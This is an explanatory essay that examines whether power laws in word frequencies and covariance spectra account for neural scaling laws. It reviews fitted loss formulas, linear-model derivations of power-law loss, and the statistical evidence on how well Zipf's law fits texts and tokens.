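# Do power laws in word frequencies and data covariance explain neural scaling laws?

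## The argument from Zipf's law to scaling laws

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, its training data or the computing power behind its training run. For language models the usual measure of performance is the test loss. The model reads text that was absent from its training data and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or word fragment). The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the loss of more than 400 language models with a formula that has since become standard:

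L = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is partly unpredictable. A and B are constants. The parameter exponent α_N and the data exponent α_D determine how fast the other two terms shrink as N and D grow.

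*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of DeepMind's data points, recovered from a published figure, and obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α_N = 0.348 and α_D = 0.366. With D held at 100 billion tokens, these values give the following losses.

| Parameters N | Parameter term A/N^α_N | Total loss L |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 2.81 |
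| 1 billion | 0.36 | 2.37 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in N cuts the parameter term by 55%, but the total loss falls by 16% with the first increase and only 8% with the second, because the floor and the data term do not change. Halving the parameter term takes a model about 7 times larger when α_N is 0.348, but would take one about 9,000 times larger if α_N were 0.076, the value that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020.

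The formula doesn't explain why the loss should fall as a power of N and D. One answer, which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) calls "a popular suggestion", is that the power law in the loss comes from a power law already in the data. The paper's first example of a power law in data is Zipf's law.

### Zipf's law, covariance and spectra

Two quantities obey a power law when one is proportional to a fixed power of the other. Doubling one always multiplies the other by the same factor, and plotting them on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. Zipf's law is a power law for word frequencies. The frequency f_k of the k-th most common word is proportional to k^-s, where the Zipf exponent s is close to 1 in natural text. The second most common word therefore occurs about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often.

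Zipf's law implies that word frequencies are very uneven. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* reports that 0.3% of English word types account for half of all running words. The law is only approximate, however. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 books, and the best version fitted a little over 40% of them.

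Theories of scaling mostly start from a different object, the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of input features varies together. A corpus of eleven words is enough to show what it is. Suppose "the" occurs six times, "cat" three times and "sat" twice, which is Zipf's law with s = 1. Represent each word by three numbers, one per vocabulary entry, with a 1 for the word that is present and 0 for the others. The covariance of two of these numbers is the average of their product after subtracting each one's mean:

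| | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 0.248 | −0.149 | −0.099 |
| **cat** | −0.149 | 0.198 | −0.050 |
| **sat** | −0.099 | −0.050 | 0.149 |

The diagonal holds the variance of each feature. The other entries are negative because the presence of one word rules out the other two. We can rotate the axes so that the new features no longer vary together, and the variance along each new axis is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The eigenvalues are 0.383, 0.212 and 0. The first direction contrasts "the" with the other two words, and the second mainly separates "cat" from "sat". The third has no variance because the three original features always add up to 1. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest.

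Three eigenvalues are too few to show a power law. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, or with features that describe whole passages, the spectrum has a long tail, and the hypothesis is that this tail follows λ_k ∝ k^-b for some spectral exponent b. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, explain why that shape would matter. In many data-analysis problems, a few directions carry most of the variance, and a gap in the spectrum separates them from the rest, which an analyst can discard as noise. A power-law spectrum has no such gap, so however many directions a model has captured, the next one still carries a little more variance for a larger model to learn.

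### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The frequencies of words in text follow a power law.
2. The spectrum of the data's covariance matrix follows a power law as well.
3. The features that a network computes from the data keep a power-law spectrum.
4. A linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features, has a power-law test loss when its features have such a spectrum.
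5. Large networks scale as linear models do.

It follows that the loss of a large language model falls as a power law in N and D.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge stated the argument most directly in a 2025 blog post, as a working hypothesis about which he was considerably uncertain. On Millidge's account, a network learns the eigendirections of its data in parallel, each at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue, so it learns the large ones first. A bigger model or a longer training run allows it to learn directions with smaller eigenvalues too. Linear networks provably learn in this order, and Millidge conjectured that nonlinear ones do broadly the same, which is premise 5. The account also assumes that learning a direction lowers the loss in proportion to its eigenvalue. This assumption can fail because a direction can have a large variance and still be useless for predicting the next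 token.

Millidge (2026) restated the thesis in a follow-up, *Whence the Fractals in our Stars*: "The ultimate source of the scaling laws are in the data". In this account, the architecture and the training objective still matter, but as possible bottlenecks. Next-token prediction rewards a model for learning almost any structure in the text, so the loss curve reflects that structure. A model trained on the same text only to label parts of speech needs a small part of the structure and is not rewarded for learning the rest.

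Maloney and colleagues summarize premises 2 to 4 with the slogan "power-law in, power-law out". These premises don't depend on word frequencies, and the same paper found approximate power laws in the spectra of photographs as well as text. Premise 1 is therefore only one possible reason to believe premise 2. Researchers don't need Zipf's law if they measure the spectrum of a text corpus directly, and they need neither premise 1 nor premise 2 if they measure the spectrum of a trained network's features. A failure of Zipf's law would undermine the popular version of the argument but not premises 2 to 4.

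Premise 4 is mathematical, and several groups have proved versions of it. The first three premises are empirical claims about text and networks. Premise 2 follows less directly from premise 1 than it seems to, because Zipf's law describes the frequencies of single words, whereas a covariance matrix describes pairs of features, and its spectrum depends on how one turns words into numbers. The argument depends most on premise 5, which has the least support. Barkeshli and colleagues object that the solvable theories use linear models and squared error, which is "rather far" from the way language models train. Maloney and colleagues take the success of their own model, whose features are random and fixed, as a hint that feature learning is probably inessential to scaling laws, but they add that their results may not carry over to networks that do learn features.

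### Three readings of "justify"

The claim that power laws in data justify scaling laws can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

On the weakest reading, a power law in the data is *sufficient* for a scaling law, given a reasonable learner. Theorems usually prove this kind of claim. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives a power-law loss for kernel regression, a kind of linear model, from a power-law tail in the covariance spectrum, and extends the result to Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, does not use covariance. The proof goes from Zipf's law to the growth of vocabulary with text length (Heaps' law), then to a slow, power-law growth in the information that a text accumulates (Hilberg's hypothesis), and finally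 to the scaling of loss.

Each step in that argument relies on its own assumptions. Hilberg's hypothesis fails for any source that draws its words independently, even if their frequencies follow Zipf's law, so Zipf's law alone is not enough for the proof.

Millidge now accepts a similar limit, and calls a power-law spectrum "necessary but not sufficient". The follow-up post gives a counterexample that pools flips from many biased coins, with the biases spread evenly over a logarithmic scale. The pooled data can show a power law, but the only thing to learn about each coin is its bias. A learner estimates these biases quickly and then stops improving. On Millidge's revised view, scaling requires a power law in the *predictive* information, with something useful left to learn at every level of detail.

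The claim that the power law is *necessary* is much stronger, since a single clean counterexample refutes it. Maloney and colleagues come close to asserting it when they list a "lack of universality" among their main results. In their analysis, the datasets that produce scaling laws are those with power-law spectra, and a linear model on independent Gaussian noise shows no scaling law. That result holds within the family of models they solved. Barkeshli and colleagues report scaling laws in small Transformers trained on random walks over graphs with no power law in them. This is direct evidence against necessity for the kind of network that matters here, but it doesn't affect the claim that a power law is sufficient.

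The most useful reading of "explain", and the hardest to satisfy, is that the data's power law *predicts the exponents*. Such a theory computes α_N or α_D from a statistic of the text, and can turn out to be wrong. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta et al., 2026) attempts this for the data exponent, using two measured properties of text. A theory can correctly predict a power law but get its exponent wrong. For example, Dębowski takes formulas from an earlier Zipf-based theory, inserts a measured growth exponent for text of about 0.8, and obtains α_D = 0.2 and α_N = 0.25. These are about two and three times the values from Kaplan and colleagues, 0.095 and 0.076.

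### How the fit changes the exponent

The measured exponents are too uncertain for a miss of that size to settle the matter, mainly because they depend on how the fit treats irreducible loss. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) estimated α_N ≈ 0.083 from the first six models in Pythia, a public series of language models of different sizes. Their formula had no term for irreducible loss, E. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the same six points with E included, the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error fell almost tenfold.

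On logarithmic axes, the slope of the loss against N is α_N multiplied by the parameter term's share of the total loss. In the table at the start of this section, α_N is always 0.348, but the slope is about 0.10 at 100 million parameters, 0.05 at 1 billion and 0.03 at 10 billion. A straight line fitted to such points has an average of these slopes, so it badly underestimates the exponent. The curve also flattens as models grow, so a reader could think scaling is ending even though the formula holds exactly.

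Including E does not remove the problem, because the fit must estimate E together with the other parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose fitting program stopped too early, reported E = 1.693 and α_D = 0.285. Besiroglu and colleagues used the same formula and found E = 1.817 and α_D = 0.366.

The gap is large enough to change whether a theory fits the data. Michaud and colleagues assume that networks learn discrete skills whose frequencies of use follow Zipf's law, and derive α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N). With the original α_N of 0.339, this predicts an α_D of 0.253, fairly close to the reported 0.285. With the refitted α_N, it predicts 0.258 against a measured 0.366, far outside the standard error of 0.02. α_D may not have a single value, either. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the DeepMind data separately for each model size, it ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.6.

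The ambiguity grows when the curve is extrapolated. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of published training runs and searched for alternative parameter values that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation in the standard procedure, but on synthetic data they found a 75-fold difference even between fits within 1% of the best possible.

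Anyone extrapolating a scaling curve therefore has to choose among formulas that the existing data barely distinguish, and a theory of what causes the curve is one of the few independent grounds for choosing. The cause also affects when the curve should fail. If models inherit their power law from text, scaling should falter once they exhaust the range over which text follows a power law. A cause in the architecture or training method would put the limit somewhere else.

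## How a power-law spectrum gives a linear model a power-law loss

The core of premise 4 takes only a few lines of mathematics. Take a linear model that predicts some number, the target, from a set of features. We can rotate the features so that no two of them vary together, as in the three-word example, which leaves feature k with variance λ_k. Suppose that the target is itself a weighted sum of these features, with weight w_k on feature k. A model that has found the right weights for the first K directions, and still puts zero weight on the rest, has an average squared error of

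L(K) = Σ w_k² λ_k, summed over all k > K

Each missing direction adds a term of its own. No cross terms appear, because the features don't vary together.

The easiest case is a target spread evenly over the directions, with every w_k equal to 1. The loss is then just the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. If λ_k = k^-b, an integral approximates this sum well:

L(K) ≈ K^-(b−1) / (b−1)

So a spectral exponent of b gives a loss exponent of b − 1. With b = 1.5, the loss is 2/√K, which is 0.2 after 100 directions and 0.02 after 10,000. Each hundredfold increase in K cuts the loss tenfold.

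If each eigenvalue were instead half the one before it, each new direction would halve the loss, and 20 directions would remove all but about a millionth of it.

### Parameters and data

K is a number of directions, but scaling laws are stated in terms of parameters and data. In most of these theories the model has N features, each a random mixture of the underlying directions, and one adjustable weight per feature. Directions with large variance dominate any random mixture, so N mixtures recover roughly the first N directions. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* that, with high probability, the N eigenvalues of the mixtures match the first N eigenvalues of the original data up to constant factors.

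Data impose a similar limit, since D examples span at most D directions. K is therefore proportional to the smaller of N and D. If training continues until the loss stops falling, the even target gives α_N = α_D = b − 1.

The exponents for data and model size agree because of a symmetry in the algebra. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) showed that swapping random features for random training points turns the loss of a small model with unlimited data into the loss of a large model with limited data. The paper also tested the prediction on random-feature models of handwritten digits. Shrinking the images to different resolutions gave spectra of different steepness, and both exponents followed b − 1.

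The plentiful resource has a different exponent. If D is much larger than N, the loss is near a plateau that N determines, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/D whatever the spectrum. Bahri and colleagues call this scaling variance-limited, and call the kind that depends on the spectrum resolution-limited. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, stress that both occur in the same model, resolution-limited scaling for the scarce resource and variance-limited scaling for the plentiful one, so they are not separate regimes. A researcher who varies only the plentiful resource will measure an exponent of 1, which gives no information about the data's spectrum.

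Bahri and colleagues also gave a reason to expect power-law spectra that doesn't depend on word frequencies. Kernel regression makes predictions using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. If the inputs lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface and the kernel has t continuous derivatives, its eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as k^-(1 + t/d). A kernel that just meets this bound has b − 1 = t/d, so the loss falls slowly when the surface has many dimensions.

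### Training time

With squared error and rotated features, each step of gradient descent shrinks the gap between w_k and its correct value by a fraction proportional to λ_k. After t steps, the remaining gap is proportional to e^(−λ_k t), if we measure t in suitable units. The gap therefore barely shrinks until t reaches about 1/λ_k, which is k^b.

With b = 1.5, direction 100 takes about 1,000 units of time and direction 10,000 about a million. More generally, a model has learned about t^(1/b) directions by time t. Putting this in place of K gives

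L ∝ t^-(b−1)/b

For b = 1.5 the exponent is 1/3, so a tenfold cut in loss, which took 100 times as many directions, takes 1,000 times as many steps. Millidge's description of a network that learns its eigendirections in parallel, large ones first, is exact in this setting.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated the average loss of kernel regression from its spectrum at finite sample sizes, where other work had offered bounds. Their result describes a model after training has finished. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, later added training time by solving a random-feature model in which size, data and training time can each be the bottleneck. Their model explains why the same spectrum produces different exponents for time and size. The model's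 size limits how many directions it can represent, and it learns the directions with small eigenvalues disproportionately slowly, so training time limits how many of them it has learned.

### The target matters as well as the spectrum

The even target was a convenience. The loss depends on the products w_k² λ_k, and the weights can change how fast these fall. Suppose that they fall as k^-(r+1). The part of the target beyond the first K directions then shrinks as K^-r, where r is the target-tail exponent. The even target is the special case r = b − 1. Repeating the two derivations gives

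L ∝ N^-r in model size, and L ∝ t^-(r/b) in training time

The law for compute follows by balancing these two. Compute C is roughly N × t, because every training step adjusts all N parameters. A large model with a short training run has room for directions that training never reaches. A small model with a long run has used up its room, and further steps achieve little. The loss is roughly N^-r + t^-(r/b), and for a fixed C it is lowest when the two terms are of similar size, which requires t ∝ N^b. C is then proportional to N^(1+b), so the best N is proportional to C^(1/(1+b)), and

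L ∝ C^-(r/(1+b))

For the even target with b = 1.5, a hundredfold increase in compute is best used to train a model 6.3 times larger for 16 times longer, which reduces the loss by a factor of 2.5. A steeper spectrum shifts the balance further towards training time, and the two grow equally only when b is close to 1. Bordelon and colleagues also considered using the compute to train several small models and average their predictions. This is a poor substitute for training one larger model, because averaging removes the random differences between the models but cannot add the directions that they all lack.

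Two targets on the same spectrum, with b = 1.5, show how much depends on r:

| | Even target | Concentrated target |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weight w_k² | 1 | k^-0.5 |
| Contribution to the target, w_k² λ_k | k^-1.5 | k^-2 |
| Target-tail exponent r | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cut in loss from K = 100 to K = 10,000 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Exponent in training time, r/b | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Exponent in compute, r/(1+b) | 0.20 | 0.40 |

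The covariance matrix alone is not enough to predict either column. If the target depends on only the first 50 directions, for example, the loss reaches its floor at K = 50, even if the spectrum follows a perfect power law for millions more directions. A power-law spectrum therefore guarantees a scaling law only if the target also meets a condition. Millidge's later requirement that the power law lie in the predictive information amounts to the same condition.

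The tail of the target predicts learning curves on real images fairly well. In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) trained kernel regression to separate odd from even handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and two groups of object classes in small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They projected the labels onto the eigenvectors of the kernel and measured how quickly the part beyond rank D shrank as D grew. This gave a predicted α_D of 0.36 for the digits and 0.07 for the photographs, against measured values of about 0.4 and 0.1, which they describe as good agreement. But for the photographs, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data if the exponent is 0.1 and about 20,000 times if it is 0.07, so a prediction this close can still be of little use for forecasting.

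Spigler and colleagues also derived a cap on the exponent for synthetic data on a regular grid. In the notation used here, α_D is the smaller of r and 2b, so an easier target no longer raises the exponent once r reaches 2b, the limit set by the kernel. Bordelon and colleagues found the same cap and judged that natural data rarely reach it.

Changing the target doesn't always change the exponent, because the exponent depends only on the tail. Bahri and colleagues trained image networks on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged the classes into broader categories, which changed the loss but not α_D. Adding noise to the input images did change the same kind of exponent considerably. These deep networks learn their own features, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about linear models. Still, it suggests that related tasks on the same data can share a value of r.

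### Single-pass training

Language models usually see each piece of text once or a few times, rather than training on a fixed dataset until the loss stops falling. Lin and colleagues studied the single-pass case, in which gradient descent uses each example for one step and then discards it. Training time and data are then the same quantity, up to a logarithmic factor. With the even target, this case gives α_N = b − 1 but α_D = (b − 1)/b.

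Bahri and colleagues, and Bordelon and colleagues, had derived each exponent with methods from statistical physics, letting the other resources grow without limit. Lin and colleagues mainly added rigour, by proving upper and lower bounds that hold for any finite N and D together and differ only by constant factors. In their simulations with b = 1.5, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for model size and 0.34 for data, compared with predictions of 0.5 and 0.33. With b = 2, they were 1.07 and 0.49, compared with predictions of 1 and 0.5.

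The same proof explains why scaling laws contain no term for fitting noise, even though textbook statistics predicts that a larger model fits more of the noise in its training data and should eventually get worse. Lin and colleagues show that the error from fitting noise exists but shrinks faster than the other errors. A single pass over the data is too short to reach the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, so the extra parameters of a larger model fit little noise there. Repeated passes weaken this effect, and *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* is one of the later papers on that case.

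 As the title of that 2025 paper indicates, reusing data can also improve the scaling.

The labels in this theory contain noise, much as text is partly unpredictable. With this noise, the formulas of Lin and colleagues imply that α_D cannot exceed α_N/(1 + α_N), even with the best step size, for any spectrum and target in the range where their bounds match. Michaud and colleagues predict that α_D equals this ceiling, but the refitted DeepMind α_D is far above it. Single-pass linear regression therefore can't reproduce the refitted exponents with any spectrum and target in that range. This counts against premise 5 and leaves premise 4 intact. The result depends on the refit, since DeepMind's original α_D is much closer to the ceiling set by its original α_N.

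The compute law has exceptions too. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Paquette and colleagues, 2024) divides compute-optimal scaling into several phases, so no single formula covers every combination of spectrum and target.

### A model in which the power law ends

The derivations so far assume an infinite spectrum. Maloney and colleagues used a finite one, so they could calculate what happens where it ends. In their model, each data point has M latent features, which are hidden Gaussian variables, and the variance of the kth feature is proportional to k^-b. The target is the sum of all M features, with random weights of the same typical size, so it is an even target. The learner receives only N random mixtures of the features and fits its weights to D examples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

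With the best penalty, and with N and D far below M, the loss closely follows

L = L_0 (1/N + 1/D)^(b−1)

where L_0 is a constant. This is the bottleneck formula. Take b = 1.5 and D = 10,000. Increasing N from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the loss by 57%, and a further increase to 100,000 lowers it by 26%. After that, even an infinitely large model would gain only another 5%, because the data have become the bottleneck. A flattening curve may therefore mean only that one resource has outgrown the other.

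This behaviour depends on the separation between latent features and model features. In a simpler version, where the learner receives the latent features directly, adding features also makes the target more complicated, and the loss does not fall as a power of N.

This simpler version also explains why unstructured data give no scaling law. If every latent feature has the same variance, each new example reveals an equal share of the target, and without noise the simpler model's loss falls linearly, as 1 − D/M. With M = 1,000, the first 100 examples remove 10% of the loss and the first 500 remove half. On logarithmic axes the curve is almost flat until D approaches M and then drops steeply. The loss can follow a power law only if the early directions matter much more than the later ones.

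#### What happens at M

Without label noise, the loss falls to zero once both N and D exceed M, because the learner then has enough features to represent every latent direction and enough examples to determine every weight. If N already exceeds M, the loss drops abruptly as D approaches M.

With label noise, the learner still has M weights to estimate, and more examples average away the noise, so the loss falls as 1/D for every value of b. This is faster than D^-(b−1) when b is below 2 and slower when b is above 2. The exponents measured for language models are well below 1, so in this model, when the power law ends because there is no structure left to learn, the loss would fall faster towards its floor.

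Maloney and colleagues saw no sign of M in the published curves for language models. They proposed to look for it by fitting an extended formula:

L = L_0 [(1/N + 1/D)^(b−1) − (1/M)^(b−1)]

The new term is a constant, however, and a language model's loss already contains an unknown constant, the irreducible loss E. If we add E to the formula, a fit to models smaller than M can determine only the difference E − L_0/M^(b−1). The same curve therefore fits a high E with a small M or a lower E with an infinite M. A forecaster who mistakes the fitted constant for E may extrapolate to a loss that no model can reach.

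The spectrum can also change without warning long before M. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as k^-1.5 up to direction 1,000 and as k^-2 after it, with an even target. Between K = 10 and K = 100 the loss falls with an average exponent of about 0.54, and beyond K = 1,000 with an exponent of 1. The scaling law for the smaller models would look ordinary but have the wrong exponent for the larger ones. Safe extrapolation requires evidence about directions that existing models have not learned, and a good fit to existing losses provides very little.

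#### A longer spectrum without a longer scaling law

Maloney and colleagues also found a limit to their own account. They passed their synthetic data through a random nonlinear layer with 5,000 features, many more than the number of input dimensions. The layer extended the power law in the spectrum, as it does for natural images, but the loss stopped falling once D exceeded the number of input dimensions. With images of handwritten 7s and 9s, which have 784 pixels each, the loss kept falling well beyond 784 examples.

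Their explanation is that the synthetic inputs had already lost much of the information that determines the target. The nonlinear layer created new directions with suitable variances, but nothing made them line up with the target. In natural images, the pixels seem to retain that information, and a nonlinear layer can extract it. A power-law spectrum in a network's features is therefore weak evidence for premise 3 unless someone also measures how much of the target lies along the later directions.

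### The assumptions

The proofs and calculations above rely on four assumptions, and language modelling strains all of them.

- The loss is squared error, which makes it a sum with one term for each direction. The loss that language models minimise does not split up in this way.
- The features are fixed, so the spectrum settles the order of learning before training starts. When Bordelon and colleagues tested their theory on an image network, it predicted the compute scaling of the linearised version but not of the network that learned its own features.
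- The data are close to Gaussian. Maloney and colleagues use this throughout. Lin and colleagues can prove their general upper bounds under a weaker condition, but their lower bounds need it. Vectors that contain a single 1 among 50,000 zeros, as in the word-count representation, are far from Gaussian.
- The spectral exponent b is above 1. Otherwise the sum of the eigenvalues grows without limit as the number of directions increases. Lin and colleagues show that for spectra just steep enough to avoid this, the loss falls only as a power of the logarithm of N, which matters for text because the Zipf exponent is itself close to 1.

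## How well word and token frequencies fit Zipf's law

The usual evidence for premise 1, that word frequencies follow a power law, is a plot of each word's frequency in a text against its rank, from most to least common, on logarithmic axes. A power law would give a straight line, and most texts come close to one.

Many curves that aren't power laws also look nearly straight on log-log axes. If the slope steepens steadily from −0.5 at the left of the plot to −2 at the right, no single exponent describes the data, but a straight line fitted to evenly spaced points on the curve still has an R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) of 0.98. Ranking also hides scatter that might expose a bad fit. Because researchers assign ranks from the counts, frequency can never rise with rank, even by chance.

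The fitted slope can be wrong even when the data follow a power law. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and tried to recover the exponent. A least-squares line through the histogram gave 1.5. A line through the ranked data gave 2.57 with a stated error of 0.006, less than a tenth of the true error. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, gave 2.49.

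None of these methods shows whether the data follow a power law at all, since each returns a best-fitting exponent for any data. That question needs a goodness-of-fit test. For word counts, it works like this:

1. Fit the exponent by maximum likelihood.
2. For every n, compare the share of distinct words that occur at least n times with the share that the fitted law predicts, and record the largest gap.
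3. Generate many artificial texts from the fitted law, refit each one and record its largest gap.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of artificial texts whose gap is at least as large as the real one.

A small p-value means that a true power law would rarely produce a fit this bad. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. They then compare it with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Passing the test shows only that the data are consistent with a power law, and a short text can pass because it has too little data to reveal a deviation. In a very long text, the law can fail the test because of deviations too small to matter.

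### Single books

Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues ran this kind of test on 31,075 English texts from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly literary works. They first had to define Zipf's law precisely, because three versions of it that match for common words differ for rare ones.

In the rank version, which corresponds to the usual plot, the share of distinct words that occur at least n times follows an exact power law. In the histogram version, the number of words that occur exactly n times follows one. In the sampling version, which the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot derived, the underlying vocabulary follows an exact law and a text is a series of independent draws from it. With s = 1.1, the three versions give very different predictions about rare words. The last column shows how many texts passed at the 0.05 level with an exponent fitted to each text.

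| Version | Distinct words that occur once | Distinct words that occur twice | Texts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 47% | 16% | 40% |
| Histogram | 57% | 15% | 15% |
| Sampling | 91% | 4% | almost none |

About 40% of the texts pass the test for the rank version, compared with the roughly 95% that would pass if it were exactly true of every text. The share is higher for texts of 10,000 to 100,000 words, and 48% of all the texts fail both the rank and histogram versions. The histogram version fits slightly more texts than the rank version below about 13,000 words but almost none above 100,000.

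The sampling version is the closest to what premise 1 requires, because a theory of learning is about the underlying frequencies, not the counts in one book. But its failure doesn't rule out a power law in those frequencies, because it also assumes that words occur independently and that the vocabulary is unlimited, and either assumption could have caused the failure.

The exponent s also varied, mostly between 0.84 and 1.18 among the texts that passed the test for the rank version. It tended to be larger in longer texts, which Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues could not explain.

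Their test is demanding because a single adjustable number has to account for every word from the rarest to "the". In *Zipf's law for word frequencies*, Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2014) required a power law only above some minimum frequency, provided that it covered at least a hundredfold range. They found one in all ten of the long novels they examined, in four languages. It usually held over a 300-fold to 3,000-fold range of frequencies, with s between 0.88 and 1.20. Replacing each word with its dictionary form, so that "houses" counts as "house", changed the exponents little but tended to shorten the range. They also considered Clauset and colleagues' criterion too strict, citing evidence that it can reject data simulated from a true power law.

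Much of this disagreement is about which words to include. Corral and colleagues fit only the words at or above the minimum frequency. The scaling argument depends on the rare words they exclude, because a larger model is supposed to improve by learning rarer things.

### Large collections of text

Training sets mix millions of documents, and large collections deviate from Zipf's law in systematic ways. Piantadosi's 2014 review called natural language "near-Zipfian". *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* adopts the term and notes consistent errors at both ends of the frequency scale.

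The top few words are often less frequent than Zipf's law predicts, which may be partly because researchers don't count punctuation marks as words. Stanisz, Drożdż and Kwapień (2024), in *Complex systems approach to natural language*, found that the law largely holds for the most frequent words if punctuation marks are counted too. If two punctuation marks belong at the top of the list and someone leaves them out, the k-th remaining word really has rank k + 2, so its frequency is proportional to 1/(k + 2) and the top of the curve flattens. Mandelbrot's correction to Zipf's law adds a constant to the rank in the same way. Language models read punctuation as tokens, so this deviation should matter less for them.

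The deviation among rare words is a bigger problem for the scaling argument. In 2001 Ferrer i Cancho and Solé reported two regimes in large corpora, with frequency falling faster among rare words than among common ones. *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws* shows the same pattern in the combined Gutenberg texts, where the exponent is about 1 for common words and above 2 for rare ones. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues note that in large mixed collections the law seems to hold only when rare words are excluded.

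If the exponent changes from 1 to 2 at high ranks, rare words make up much less of the text. In a vocabulary of a million words, those beyond rank 10,000 would make up 32% of running text if the exponent were 1 throughout, but 9% if it changed to 2 at that rank. A researcher who fitted only the 10,000 most common words would see a good power law, but extrapolating it would overestimate the rarer words' share of the text more than threefold.

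### From words to tokens

Most language models divide text into tokens by byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a corpus into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words become single tokens, while rare words stay split into fragments that they share with other words. *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (He, Zeng and Jiang, 2025) gives the example of "invisible footprints", which byte-pair encoding with a vocabulary of 30,000 splits into "in", "visible", "foot" and "prints".

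With a small vocabulary, the plot of token frequency against rank is clearly curved, and it straightens as the vocabulary grows. For English, He and colleagues measured an R² of 0.69 with 2,000 tokens, 0.83 with 10,000 and 0.94 with 40,000. In *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, Berman and Stapleton (2026) applied byte-pair encoding to film reviews one merge at a time, and the fitted exponent moved towards 1.

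Both groups fitted least-squares lines, which measure how straight the curve is but don't test for a power law. He et al. chose R² partly because the standard goodness-of-fit statistic is insensitive to the ends of the distribution, which is a fair complaint. But an R² of 0.94 is weak evidence of a power law, since the bent curve at the start of this section has an R² of 0.98, although its points are spaced differently.

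Token frequencies become more uneven as the vocabulary grows beyond the usual sizes. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) found this by comparing vocabularies from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens on the same text. At 24,000, over 95% of the 2,500 most common words already had their own token, so further tokens went mainly to rarer strings. The shape of the token frequency curve therefore depends partly on the choice of vocabulary size, whereas the scaling argument treats the power law as a property of language.

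Barkeshli and colleagues counted tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer. They describe the curve for single tokens as a standard Zipf plot. Pairs of adjacent tokens follow a broken power law, which has different exponents over different ranges of rank. The corpus contains about 130 million distinct pairs, roughly 5% of those possible with the vocabulary. About three quarters of these pairs occur five times or fewer. The researchers judged the shapes of both curves from plots, without a goodness-of-fit test.

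The single-token curve also ends at 50,257 tokens, the size of GPT-2's vocabulary. A training set of billions of tokens contains nearly all of them many times, so new tokens soon stop appearing during training. If scaling laws come from frequencies, they must come from the frequencies of longer units, such as pairs, phrases or whole contexts. Phrases may fit Zipf's law better than single words do, according to work by Williams and colleagues that *Zipf’s law in China’s local government work reports* cites. But the FineWeb-Edu counts for token pairs show a break.

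### Do models learn better from Zipfian tokens?

He et al. make the stronger claim that models perform best when their tokens follow Zipf's law. They trained small models on English, DNA sequences and written descriptions of molecules, with a range of vocabulary sizes for each, and compared the models' scores on standard tasks with the R² of the token curve. As vocabulary size increased, both rose steeply and then levelled off, but they peaked at different vocabulary sizes.

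| Data | Vocabulary with the best average score | Vocabulary with the best Zipf fit |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| DNA | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Molecules | 3,000 | 5,000 |

Their Chinese-English translation experiments are a clearer exception. R² fell from 0.67 to 0.60 as the vocabulary grew from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, while the quality score for translation into English rose from 8.3 to 16.2.

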